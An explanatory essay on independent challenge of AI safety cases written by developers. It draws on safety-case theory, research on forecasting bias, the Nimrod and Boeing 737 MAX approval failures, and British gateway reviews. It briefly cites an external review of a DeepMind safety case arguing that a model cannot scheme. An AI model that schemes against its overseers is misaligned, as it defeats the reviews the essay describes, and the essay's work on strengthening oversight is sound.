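# Independent challenge and gateway review of AI safety cases written by developers

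## Safety cases and why their authors lean towards approval

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced the practice in its nuclear industry in 1965, and offshore oil, the railways and the military later adopted it. Companies in such fields had traditionally shown safety by following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that an operator could follow every rule without thinking through how its own plant might fail. A safety case regime requires the operator to think this through and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable for its particular system and setting.

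Since 2024 the idea has spread to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety policies, and the British government's AI Security Institute has a research programme on them. The company that wants to release a model usually writes its safety case and gains when others accept it. The traditional answer to this conflict of interest is independent challenge, in which the claims are tested by people who neither wrote them nor gain from their acceptance. One form is the gateway review, a short review by people outside a project, held before the project may pass a set decision point.

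### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on the subject, divides a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies the system, its users and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough"; the paper's example is a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The reader should presume the system unsafe until the author shows otherwise.

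Engineers often set out the reasoning in a safety case in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world. An argument is the inference from evidence to a claim, or from smaller claims to a larger one. Engineers also add defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or the inference behind it.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) outlines an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) extended one branch of it with invented details. The claim in their example is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. Three smaller claims support it, about incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and an emergency shutdown protocol. The total stays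 within seven days only if each step follows the last without a pause, so the authors state that assumption as a separate claim, where a reviewer can see it. The evidence for the shutdown step is a successful test of the protocol. The defeater is evidence that staff will not follow the protocol under pressure, which would make a test in calm conditions weak evidence of how they would act in an emergency.

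Defeaters come in three kinds. A record of an attack that went unnoticed for three weeks would rebut the seven-day claim. An incomplete test log would undermine the evidence. If staff had known the date of the drill in advance, that would undercut the inference, because even an accurate log could then prove very little.

Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues found that, for a fragment with seven necessary and independent components, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is 0.95). Parallel lines of argument for the same claim might ease the requirement, but a full case has many more than seven components. Nobody can estimate how staff will behave in a crisis to within 0.7%. The author therefore has to decide repeatedly that evidence is good enough, and a slight bias towards approval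 in each decision can determine the outcome of the whole case without any single error that a reader could find.

### Who writes the case, who reads it and what it decides

In the scheme of Buhl and colleagues, the developer produces a safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it. The decision is usually whether to release a model to the developer's own staff or its customers, though a case can also inform whether to begin a training run. Sometimes the reviewer and decision-maker are the same body, as when a nuclear regulator must approve a case before it grants a licence.

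Buhl and colleagues have a sound reason for letting the developer write the safety case, since it knows far more about its models than any regulator does. But this also makes it hard for a regulator to spot a biased case. They concede that review is subjective and that inadequate cases will sometimes pass. They also report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe they do.

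Specialists in safety engineering have since criticised the way AI researchers use the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that most AI safety cases justify a finished model at the moment of deployment because tests found nothing alarming. They point out that aircraft engineers trust an aeroplane because of decisions they made throughout its design, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. A case written at the end risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company has already decided. This criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues than to others, since they advise developers to build the case during development. A late case also gives its author a motive to favour approval, because by then the company has paid for the training, may have announced the launch, and wants to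 hear that the model is safe to deploy.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that writing safety cases is bad for researchers' judgement because it requires them to argue that a model is safe. He would rather they gathered evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of gathering evidence about risk from the first design decision onwards, but this answers Greenblatt's objection only where developers work that way.

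Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case is no longer fair evidence that the people behind it understand the system. In the past, people could hardly have written a good case without that understanding, but companies now release models under time pressure and AI can generate coherent-looking arguments. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show separately that they can explain and challenge the case they rely on. They have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

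### Honest error and motivated error

Confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can both weaken a safety case that developers write themselves, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The best evidence on how these two faults differ comes from studies of budgets and building projects.

Optimism bias is an honest tendency to expect better results than similar efforts have had. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, traced it to the inside view, in which people treat each problem as unique, anchor their forecast on their own plan and neglect past statistics. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets the plan aside and looks at how similar efforts turned out.

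The planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* how Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, once belonged to a team that badly underestimated its own work. The team was writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members' estimates of how long this would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curricula how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and its curriculum went almost unused. The members had given their first estimates honestly, but even the expert, who knew how similar teams had fared, had not thought to apply those figures to his own project. Reference-class forecasting is a formal procedure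 for reaching his second, better answer, by basing the estimate on the results of similar projects.

In strategic misrepresentation, the author knowingly understates costs or risks, or overstates benefits, to win approval. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) reprints a consultant's account of asking an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". This is a second-hand anecdote, but there is also statistical evidence. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) rejected optimism as the main cause of low estimates, because a whole profession would surely have learned from its mistakes and the estimates had not improved. *Delusions of Success* (Flyvbjerg, 2003), a published comment on an article by Lovallo and Kahneman, made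 the same argument using 70 years of transport data. Urban rail schemes had overrun their budgets by 45% on average and attracted half the forecast passengers, decade after decade.

Kahneman and Lovallo answered that one cannot take such learning for granted. They had a point, and Flyvbjerg himself later provided some support for it. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) note that a large scheme commonly takes 10 to 15 years from first plans to opening, and that many executives decide on only one in a career, so they get little chance to learn.

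The same article's comparison of rail and road is better evidence for motive. Rail promoters typically compete for discretionary grants, while road money tends to arrive in blocks. In a study of 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a main stated cause of error in 25% of the rail projects and in none of the road projects. Road builders also get more practice, as the authors admit, so incentives may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. By 2021 Flyvbjerg and Kahneman had come to agree that both biases operate and that misrepresentation tends to dominate as the stakes and political pressure rise.

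Strategic framing falls between an honest mistake and a lie. It means choosing scope, wording, thresholds or evidence so that approval follows, even if every statement is true. Flyvbjerg's terms barely allow for it, because he regards any forecast that someone adjusts under pressure as deception. That may be fair for a budget, which produces a figure that can later be compared with actual spending, but a safety case consists largely of definitions and judgements. Its author may decide which harms count as catastrophic, whether the "system" includes the tools a model can use, and how high to set a capability threshold. Each choice can be defensible even when all of them favour release.

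Honest errors and motivated ones need different remedies. An author who has made an honest error wants the right answer and will welcome data on how similar projects turned out, while one who is motivated to win approval will argue that this project is different. Flyvbjerg therefore argues that better forecasting methods need to be combined with measures of accountability: review by independent bodies, a halt to projects with inflated figures, and penalties for people who repeatedly mislead. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also suggest making whoever proposes a project pay part of any cost overrun.

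They also suggest judging which fault to expect by asking whether forecasters get quick, clear feedback and whether their incentives favour accuracy. Weather forecasters have both and show little bias. Owners of small firms have an incentive to be accurate but get poor feedback, and a third of them rate their success as certain although more than 80% of such ventures fail. The largest errors arise where both conditions are missing. By this test, an AI developer is badly placed to judge catastrophic risk, because it earns money from release and the harms are so rare that it can learn almost nothing from a run of uneventful launches about whether its arguments were sound.

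### What a favourable case is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a reader should take from a case that concludes in favour of release. Let p be the chance that the system is safe before anyone reads the case. Let a be the chance that a safe system gets a favourable case, and b the chance that an unsafe system gets one. Then

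P(safe, given a favourable case) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

In an illustrative example that does not describe any real developer, 900 of 1,000 systems are safe (p = 0.9), and 855 of those get a favourable case (a = 0.95). If skilled and hopeful authors can also produce a favourable case for 80 of the 100 unsafe systems (b = 0.8), then 935 systems pass, of which 855 are safe. A favourable case therefore raises the probability that a system is safe only from 0.90 to about 0.91. If only 10 of the unsafe systems get a favourable case (b = 0.1), then 855 of the 865 that pass are safe, and the probability rises to about 0.99.

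Barrett and colleagues also point out that a high final probability may only reflect a high starting one, so the strength of the evidence should be judged by the change between them. Here the change is about 1.4 percentage points with the lenient process and 8.8 with the strict one.

Optimism, framing and misrepresentation all raise b. The reviewer's job is to lower it. Refusing more cases across the board will not do, because the result depends on the ratio of a to b: a reviewer who halves both leaves the reader exactly where he was. The reviewer has to find what distinguishes the unsafe systems. A second formula in the same work indicates where to look. If E₁ is the developer's evidence for a claim C, and E₂ is something the reviewer adds, then

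P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

New evidence supports a safety claim most strongly when, given the developer's existing results, it would be likely if the claim were true and unlikely if it were false. Re-running the developer's own tests seldom produces such evidence, but a different test that an unsafe system would probably fail may well do so.

### What makes a reviewer independent

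In *Independence and Safety*, a discussion of self-driving cars, Koopman calls a safety review independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular answer, beyond their duty to use sound judgement. He imagines an assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, has a bonus that depends on launching on time and will dismiss anyone who refuses to sign. Formal separation only partly removes such incentives. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines levels of independence ranging from a different person in the same team to a different department, but an assessor in another department may still hold share options that become worthless if the launch slips.

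Granted competence, reviews differ on six features.

| Feature | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Who appoints | Whether the developer picks the reviewer and can pick another next time |
| Who pays | Whether the reviewer's income depends on the developer's goodwill |
| Access | Which models, documents, staff and internal systems the reviewer can examine |
| Independent estimate | Whether the reviewer works out a separate figure or risk judgement, or only checks the developer's |
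| Publication | Whether the reviewer can publish, and whether the developer can remove text first |
| Power to stop | What happens to the release if the reviewer says no |

An experiment with estate agents suggests that an independent risk estimate is needed even when the developer has already supplied one. Researchers gave experienced agents the same ten-page booklet about a house, changing only the asking price, by up to 11% either way, and the agents then visited the property. Their valuations shifted with the asking price. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, when the agents were told of the result, they maintained that the price had not influenced them. A reviewer who starts from the developer's risk estimate can be influenced in the same way, however honest he is and whoever pays him.

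Koopman asks whether a negative assessment is a veto on launch, a list of repairs to finish first, or advice that managers regularly ignore. He also wants the assessment in writing, since a company can later deny a spoken warning. He argues that if the company cannot launch without a favourable assessment, the pressure to meet the launch date becomes pressure to pass the assessment, which gives managers their own reason to want the safety work done.

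## Two aircraft approvals that reviewers failed to challenge: Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand, in southern Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that had entered service in 1969, but its safety case was only about a year old. The manufacturer had written most of the case, an independent adviser had endorsed it and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into the wider causes, concluded that a competent safety case would have caught the danger and prevented the loss.

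### How the fire hazard got past three organisations

Nimrod XV230 may have had no fault at all. A duct carrying air at around 400°C ran through a compartment at the bottom of the fuselage, close to fuel pipes. Haddon-Cave thought it most likely that fuel overflowed from a tank valve during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the aircraft, seeped in through the joints and met the hot duct. The valve and the duct were both working as designed. For this reason *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, puts the chance that nothing failed at 50% or higher. An inspector looking for broken parts would have missed the danger. Someone had to ask how two working systems could interact, and safety cases exist to make people ask such questions.

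The Ministry began to require safety cases for military aircraft in September 2002. According to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's builders, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

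BAE left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reposted by Parallel Project Training. Some hazards were in both groups, including the hot duct (Hazard H73). For many of the open hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, its managers gave the Ministry and QinetiQ the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

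Yet BAE could conceal the gaps only because its reviewers did not study its reports. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The Ministry's project team did not read them carefully either. It had given the task to a relatively junior civilian, and when the team settled the outstanding hazards, it rated H73 "tolerable". Haddon-Cave found that the civilian had been "slapdash" in assessing hazards and had then covered up his mistakes, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*. Haddon-Cave also found that the man's superiors should never have left him to run the project with so little supervision.

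A reviewer would not have needed much expertise to find errors. *MASSC Issue 3* lists several, including these four.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
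| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was absent from some parts and was in poor condition on others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year as early as 1988 |

The first error was especially harmful because a hazard looks less urgent to anyone who believes an extinguisher is fitted. An hour with the ground crew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base in Scotland, would probably have exposed all four errors. But nobody from Kinloss had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version could be opened only from one computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

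BAE first responded to the review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage did disappear, and the source of the fuel is still in some doubt. But this does not excuse the errors in the table, which would have been errors even if XV230 had landed safely.

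### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They saw their task as documenting something they already knew. BAE's chief airworthiness engineer hoped the project would win the company more work of the same kind, and he wanted an impressive set of reports on time. The content mattered less to him because he too assumed the aircraft was safe. This assumption also made dishonesty easier, because a manager who sincerely believes there is nothing to find will see little harm in hiding that the search is unfinished.

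The belief had weak support. The RAF had already lost several Nimrods, including one whose crew ditched it after a mechanical failure punctured a fuel tank and started a fire. The fleet also had not spent 30 years under the conditions that destroyed XV230. British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF began to use the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s. Flights without mid-air refuelling provided almost no evidence about whether refuelling could start a fire. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

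*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how inspectors warned in 1998 of falling staff numbers, declining experience and a growing threat to safe standards. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The Ministry then set its logistics organisation a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years, abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and removed a layer of senior oversight above the Nimrod team. The team's leader told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the team's failures, but he did not think they excused them.

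### Haddon-Cave's remedies

In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. But he had found that military safety cases generally set out to argue that an aircraft was safe and seldom examined why it might not be. He therefore proposed renaming them "risk cases", defined as reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Each aircraft type would have one concise case for its whole life. The armed services and their regulator would write it instead of paying industry to do so, and front-line crews and mechanics would have a major role. He also called for an independent Military Airworthiness Authority.

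He endorsed a related suggestion from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety specialists at the University of York. They wanted the author of a case to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to mark where someone still has to act. An open hazard is one of the main findings in a list of risks, whereas it looks like unfinished paperwork in a document that concludes the aircraft is safe.

Haddon-Cave found that auditors tended to check the process that produced a safety case rather than its substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen's inquiry began reporting in 2001, the year work started on the Nimrod safety case, so the warning was available, but it made no difference.

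The recommendation to bring the writing of safety cases in-house does not fit AI well. For Nimrod, it meant moving the work from BAE, which sells aircraft, to the RAF, whose crews fly in them and so have both practical knowledge and a strong reason to care whether they are safe. An AI developer already writes its safety cases in-house, but it also sells the system, so it has the same interest in a favourable conclusion that BAE had.

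### Is the safety case itself to blame?

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a leading critic of safety cases, thinks the problem is more fundamental than poor work by three organisations. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* she points out that people can always produce an argument that a system is safe. Those assigned to argue for safety look for supporting evidence and pay less attention to evidence against it. Leveson expects this confirmation bias to spread to regulators, who start from the developer's argument and come to share its outlook when they should be acting as adversaries. She would instead have safety engineers and reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. An engineer trying to do so would have seen H73 as worth investigating.

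Many specialists who defend safety cases accept much of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of it, such as the claim that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project, but they concede that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They argue that critics could ask the same questions about every other safety activity, and that safety cases should be judged by whether the alternatives do better. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) repeats the criticisms of both Leveson and Haddon-Cave and concludes that a good case must also explain why the system may be unsafe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a case free of the bias.

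The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have given the fullest reply. Traditional safety standards mainly specify the evidence a developer has to produce, and don't state why that evidence should show that a system is safe. Rushby (2015) notes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that the main novelty of a safety case is making this argument explicit. Critics can then attack it.

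Bloomfield and Rushby have since developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. Its standard is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that the author has searched so thoroughly for objections, or defeaters, that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) judges a case against this standard by checking whether the argument is logically sound, assessing how probable the evidence makes its claims, raising defeaters and trying to answer them, and considering the risks that remain. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires developers to guard against confirmation bias by looking for defeaters while they write. Developers must also record each defeater and its resolution, so that reviewers can see which doubts came up and how they were handled. The developer may accept the doubts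 that remain, but only as a conscious and recorded decision.

The two sides are closer on method than the tone of their dispute suggests, since both want somebody to look hard for reasons the system might fail. They disagree about whether the people who write the case can be trusted to do this. The Nimrod record supports Leveson here. BAE's staff had listed the fatal hazard and marked it as unresolved, which is roughly equivalent to recording a defeater. This made no difference, because they wanted to finish the case and no reader insisted on an answer. Assurance 2.0 would have given a diligent reviewer better material, but QinetiQ did not read the case material it already had.

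A reviewer who follows Leveson's remedy and sets out to attack will nearly always find a fault, and must then judge whether it lies in the system or only in the document. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, observes that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the argument for their safety has many flaws. This is less of a problem where the developer bears the burden of proof, because either kind of fault is then a reason to withhold approval. The difficulty of telling the two apart also makes a reviewer's counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify the decision, more useful than a list of complaints.

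In the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* on the same list, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it did not afflict the designated engineering representatives of civil aviation. These are people, often employees of the manufacturer, whom the American regulator authorises to approve designs on its behalf. Leveson had explained in the same thread that she was criticising regimes in which the regulator sets a goal and the company argues that it has met it. American airliners are certified mainly against detailed rules, so on her account they should have been less exposed to confirmation bias, but the first of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened four years after this exchange.

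### The 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights a faulty sensor gave too high a reading for the angle at which the wing met the air. The false readings repeatedly triggered a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines changed how it handled in steep manoeuvres.

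By then the arrangement Ladkin had in mind had become looser. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had once appointed individual representatives itself, but under a scheme that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them, and the FAA supervised the organisation as a whole. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in June 2020 that the FAA had eventually delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

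According to the final report of the US House of Representatives' transport committee, published in September 2020, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result and did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of these authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They had the technical knowledge and access that QinetiQ never used, but they worked for a company that needed the aircraft approved. Their position was similar to that of the assessor Koopman imagined, whose manager depends on an on-time launch.

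The second failure concerned timing, because Boeing's early safety assessment came before it made MCAS more powerful. MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the airflow and under high acceleration. The assessment rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Indonesia's accident investigators pointed out in 2019 that this rating meant Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous failure analysis required for the two higher ratings. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. It also removed the acceleration condition, so a single faulty sensor could now activate MCAS.

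The FAA should have reassessed the whole function after a change of that size, but it did not. According to the inspector general, the agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators found that Boeing had never presented MCAS in its certification documents as a complete and integrated function for the FAA to evaluate.

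The FAA produced its own risk estimate only after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts calculated that, without a correction, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency expected pilots, who had now been warned, to cope until Boeing changed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash happened three months later.

The 737 MAX was assessed under detailed rules, but its approval went wrong for much the same reason as the Nimrod's. People who stood to benefit from approval supplied most of the information, and nobody else had both the duty and the knowledge to question it. This weakens the idea that a regulator can avoid the problem by giving up safety cases. It does not refute Leveson, who never claimed that rules alone make aircraft safe.

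### Independence in name

QinetiQ was a separate company with the title of independent adviser, but its approval was worthless as evidence of safety, since someone who signs without reading is as likely to approve an unsafe aircraft as a safe one. The signature also did harm by making it look as if someone had examined the safety case. Rules about conflicts of interest would not have helped much. Koopman describes a stricter standard for self-driving vehicles, UL 4600, which requires reviewers to disclose possible conflicts and the basis for their technical competence. An adviser could meet both requirements without reading the reports. The Ministry would have learned more by asking QinetiQ which hazards it had examined and what it had found wrong.

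Boeing's representatives, by contrast, understood the aircraft, but the FAA had given its own authority to people whose careers depended on the company under review. Even a careful review by people with no such ties would not have covered the 2.5-degree version of MCAS if they had examined only the earlier 0.6-degree version. An approval therefore has to specify the version it covers and lapse when the developer makes a significant change, and the developer should not be the only one to decide which changes are significant.

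Haddon-Cave's inquiry would have scored poorly on a formal test of independence. As Pennington observes, it had no statutory powers, it sat in Ministry of Defence premises, and some of its staff were on loan from the Ministry. It still criticised ten people by name, five of them from the Ministry, including two four-star officers.

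## Gateway reviews of British government projects

The independent adviser on the Nimrod approved a safety case without reading it. By contrast, the officials who reviewed Universal Credit, a British welfare reform, identified its main faults in November 2011, 15 months before the government stopped the programme to redesign it. But they had no power to make anyone fix those faults. Their review was part of a system based on gateway reviews, which Britain has been building since 2000.

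The idea for gateway reviews came from Peter Gershon, an industrialist whom ministers had asked to examine central government procurement. In 1999 he recommended a central procurement office and a common series of checkpoints for large projects. According to a summary of the Information Tribunal's *Office of Government Commerce v IC* (2007), the government set up the Office of Government Commerce (OGC) in 2000, and the OGC introduced gateway reviews to examine IT programmes and other projects at critical stages. Responsibility for the reviews later passed to the Major Projects Authority, created in 2011, and then to the Infrastructure and Projects Authority. In April 2025 that body merged with the National Infrastructure Commission to form the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which is now responsible for the reviews.

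### The gates

Gate 0 is a review of a whole programme and can be repeated. The Home Office's identity-card programme, for example, went through it twice in seven months. The other five gates cover a single project, from its first business case to its results. Reviewers have a workbook for each gate, such as NISTA's *Gate 2 Review*.

| Gate | Name | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic assessment | Does the government need this programme, and is it likely to achieve its aims? |
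| 1 | Business justification | Does the early business case justify the project? |
| 2 | Delivery strategy | Are the assumptions in the outline business case sound, and will the proposed approach work? |
| 3 | Investment decision | Is the case strong enough to commit the main investment? |
| 4 | Readiness for service | Is the organisation ready to go live? |
| 5 | Operations review and benefits realisation | Is the service running well and producing the promised benefits? |

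The first three project gates come before the department has spent most of the money, when it can still change course cheaply. If Feakins and colleagues are right, most AI safety cases come at a stage closer to Gate 4.

Gate 5 normally falls 12 to 18 months after completion, according to the Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Gateway Review Process*. This is too late to rescue the project, but comparing promises with results gives forecasters feedback they usually lack.

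### What happens in a review

The review process starts when the project team fills in a form rating how risky its own project is. NISTA's *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews* (2026), a briefing for project teams, explains that this rating generally determines whether NISTA runs the review or leaves it to the department. Then, 12 to 14 weeks before the review, a NISTA official meets the project manager to confirm the rating, settle the scope and agree what skills the reviewers need.

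NISTA chooses the reviewers, mostly from a pool of accredited civil servants whose time costs the project nothing. If no suitable civil servant is free, NISTA may hire contractors, and the project pays for them. About two weeks before the review, the reviewers hold a three-hour planning meeting with the project team and its "senior responsible owner", the official who answers for the project's success. The owner describes the project's progress and problems, and they finalise the list of people to interview.

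The review itself is short. The November 2011 review of Universal Credit lasted five days. Reviewers read the main documents in advance and spend most of their time interviewing, on the understanding that they will not attribute comments to individuals. They usually discuss early findings with the senior owner at the end of each day, and they hand over a draft report before leaving on the last day. The owner may correct factual errors but cannot negotiate the colour rating. The final report should follow within five working days.

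A green rating means success on time, cost and quality looks highly likely and the project can go on to the next stage. Amber means success looks feasible but significant problems need attention. An amber project may continue subject to conditions, and must report to NISTA and the Treasury how it has met each one. Red means success looks unachievable and the project should not continue until its major problems are under control. NISTA then informs the Treasury and the department's accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for its spending. A follow-up review should take place within 12 weeks.

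In the OGC's time, the colours showed only how soon the project should act on the recommendations, as the High Court judge explained in *Office of Government Commerce v Information Commissioner* (2008). A red rating from 2004 was therefore not a forecast of failure, and comparing it with a modern one is misleading.

Reports normally contain six to eight recommendations, which the reviewers label "critical", "essential" or "recommended". The senior owner is responsible for acting on them. The next review team receives the old report and records in its own what the project has done about each recommendation.

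The process is fairly independent on paper, since the project does not choose its reviewers and NISTA tells it not to withhold documents. But NISTA also regards the senior owner as its "primary client" and describes the review as a partnership and "not an audit". The owner fills in a feedback form about the reviewers, who are entitled to see it. Because reviewers have little time to read, NISTA encourages the project team to think carefully about which documents to provide, which gives a team that wants a good rating some room to choose those that present the project favourably. NISTA also does not ask reviewers to estimate the project's cost themselves, as independent estimators in the United States and Norway do.

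### Advice and approval

Gateway reviewers only advise, but the Treasury can withhold money, and the largest or most unusual projects need its approval before they can proceed. NISTA notes that the Treasury often requires a review before it gives formal approval. A department that ignores its reviewers may therefore have to explain why when it next asks for funds.

In the early years of Universal Credit, the Major Projects Review Group was the link between them. This panel of senior officials from the Treasury and the Cabinet Office read the Major Projects Authority's reports, made recommendations to the head of the department and advised ministers. The Cabinet Office also had to approve spending on IT.

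### Universal Credit

Universal Credit was meant to replace six means-tested benefits with a single payment. The Department for Work and Pensions planned to put all new out-of-work claims on Universal Credit from October 2013. It had estimated that its usual method, settling the policy before building the systems, would take until April 2015. It chose a faster method that it had never tried on this scale. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in *Universal Credit* (2013) that the department could not explain how it had arrived at the October 2013 date.

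In March 2011 the first outside reviewers expressed high confidence that the department could deliver the programme, although they called the timetable demanding and pointed out that its management methods were unproven. On 1 November 2011 the department announced that more than a million people would be claiming Universal Credit by April 2014. Iain Duncan Smith, the Work and Pensions Secretary, said the programme was "on track and on time".

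Six days later a team from the Major Projects Authority carried out a project assessment review, which resembles a gateway review but has terms of reference written for the particular project. The team wanted to know how the finished system was supposed to work, how the department would keep it secure, and whether the staff had the necessary skills. It gave its recommendations on all three subjects a "high" priority. When the Authority returned in May 2012, it raised all three to "critical", along with control over suppliers, which had been a "medium" concern. In February 2013 it classed all four as "urgent".

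By April 2012 the department had carried out most of the recommendations that its internal auditors and the Authority had made since November, but it then largely stopped. By January 2013 it had not fully carried out 67% of the recommendations it received in 2012. The National Audit Office blamed this on the lack of a detailed design. Nobody had decided how the whole system would fit together, so the department could not settle what security it needed or how Universal Credit would connect with other programmes.

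The warnings did reach people with authority. The reviewers reported to the senior owner, who was also the department's chief operating officer. The programme board relied on outside reviews to follow progress because it had no adequate measures of its own. But the board was poorly placed to act, since 50 different people attended as core members during 2012. A supplier-led review that summer found a culture of "good news" reporting that discouraged people from discussing risks. The Public Accounts Committee's *Committee publishes report on the early progress of Universal Credit* (2013) describes a team that became isolated and defensive, and senior managers who learned of problems only through ad hoc reviews.

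Duncan Smith later told the House of Commons, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2013), that an internal report had confirmed his concerns about the leadership and the good-news culture, and that he had replaced the leadership team in October 2012. In September 2012, a spokesperson for the department told the BBC that the programme was "on track and on budget", but in the same month the department's internal auditors reported a significant gap in the programme's governance.

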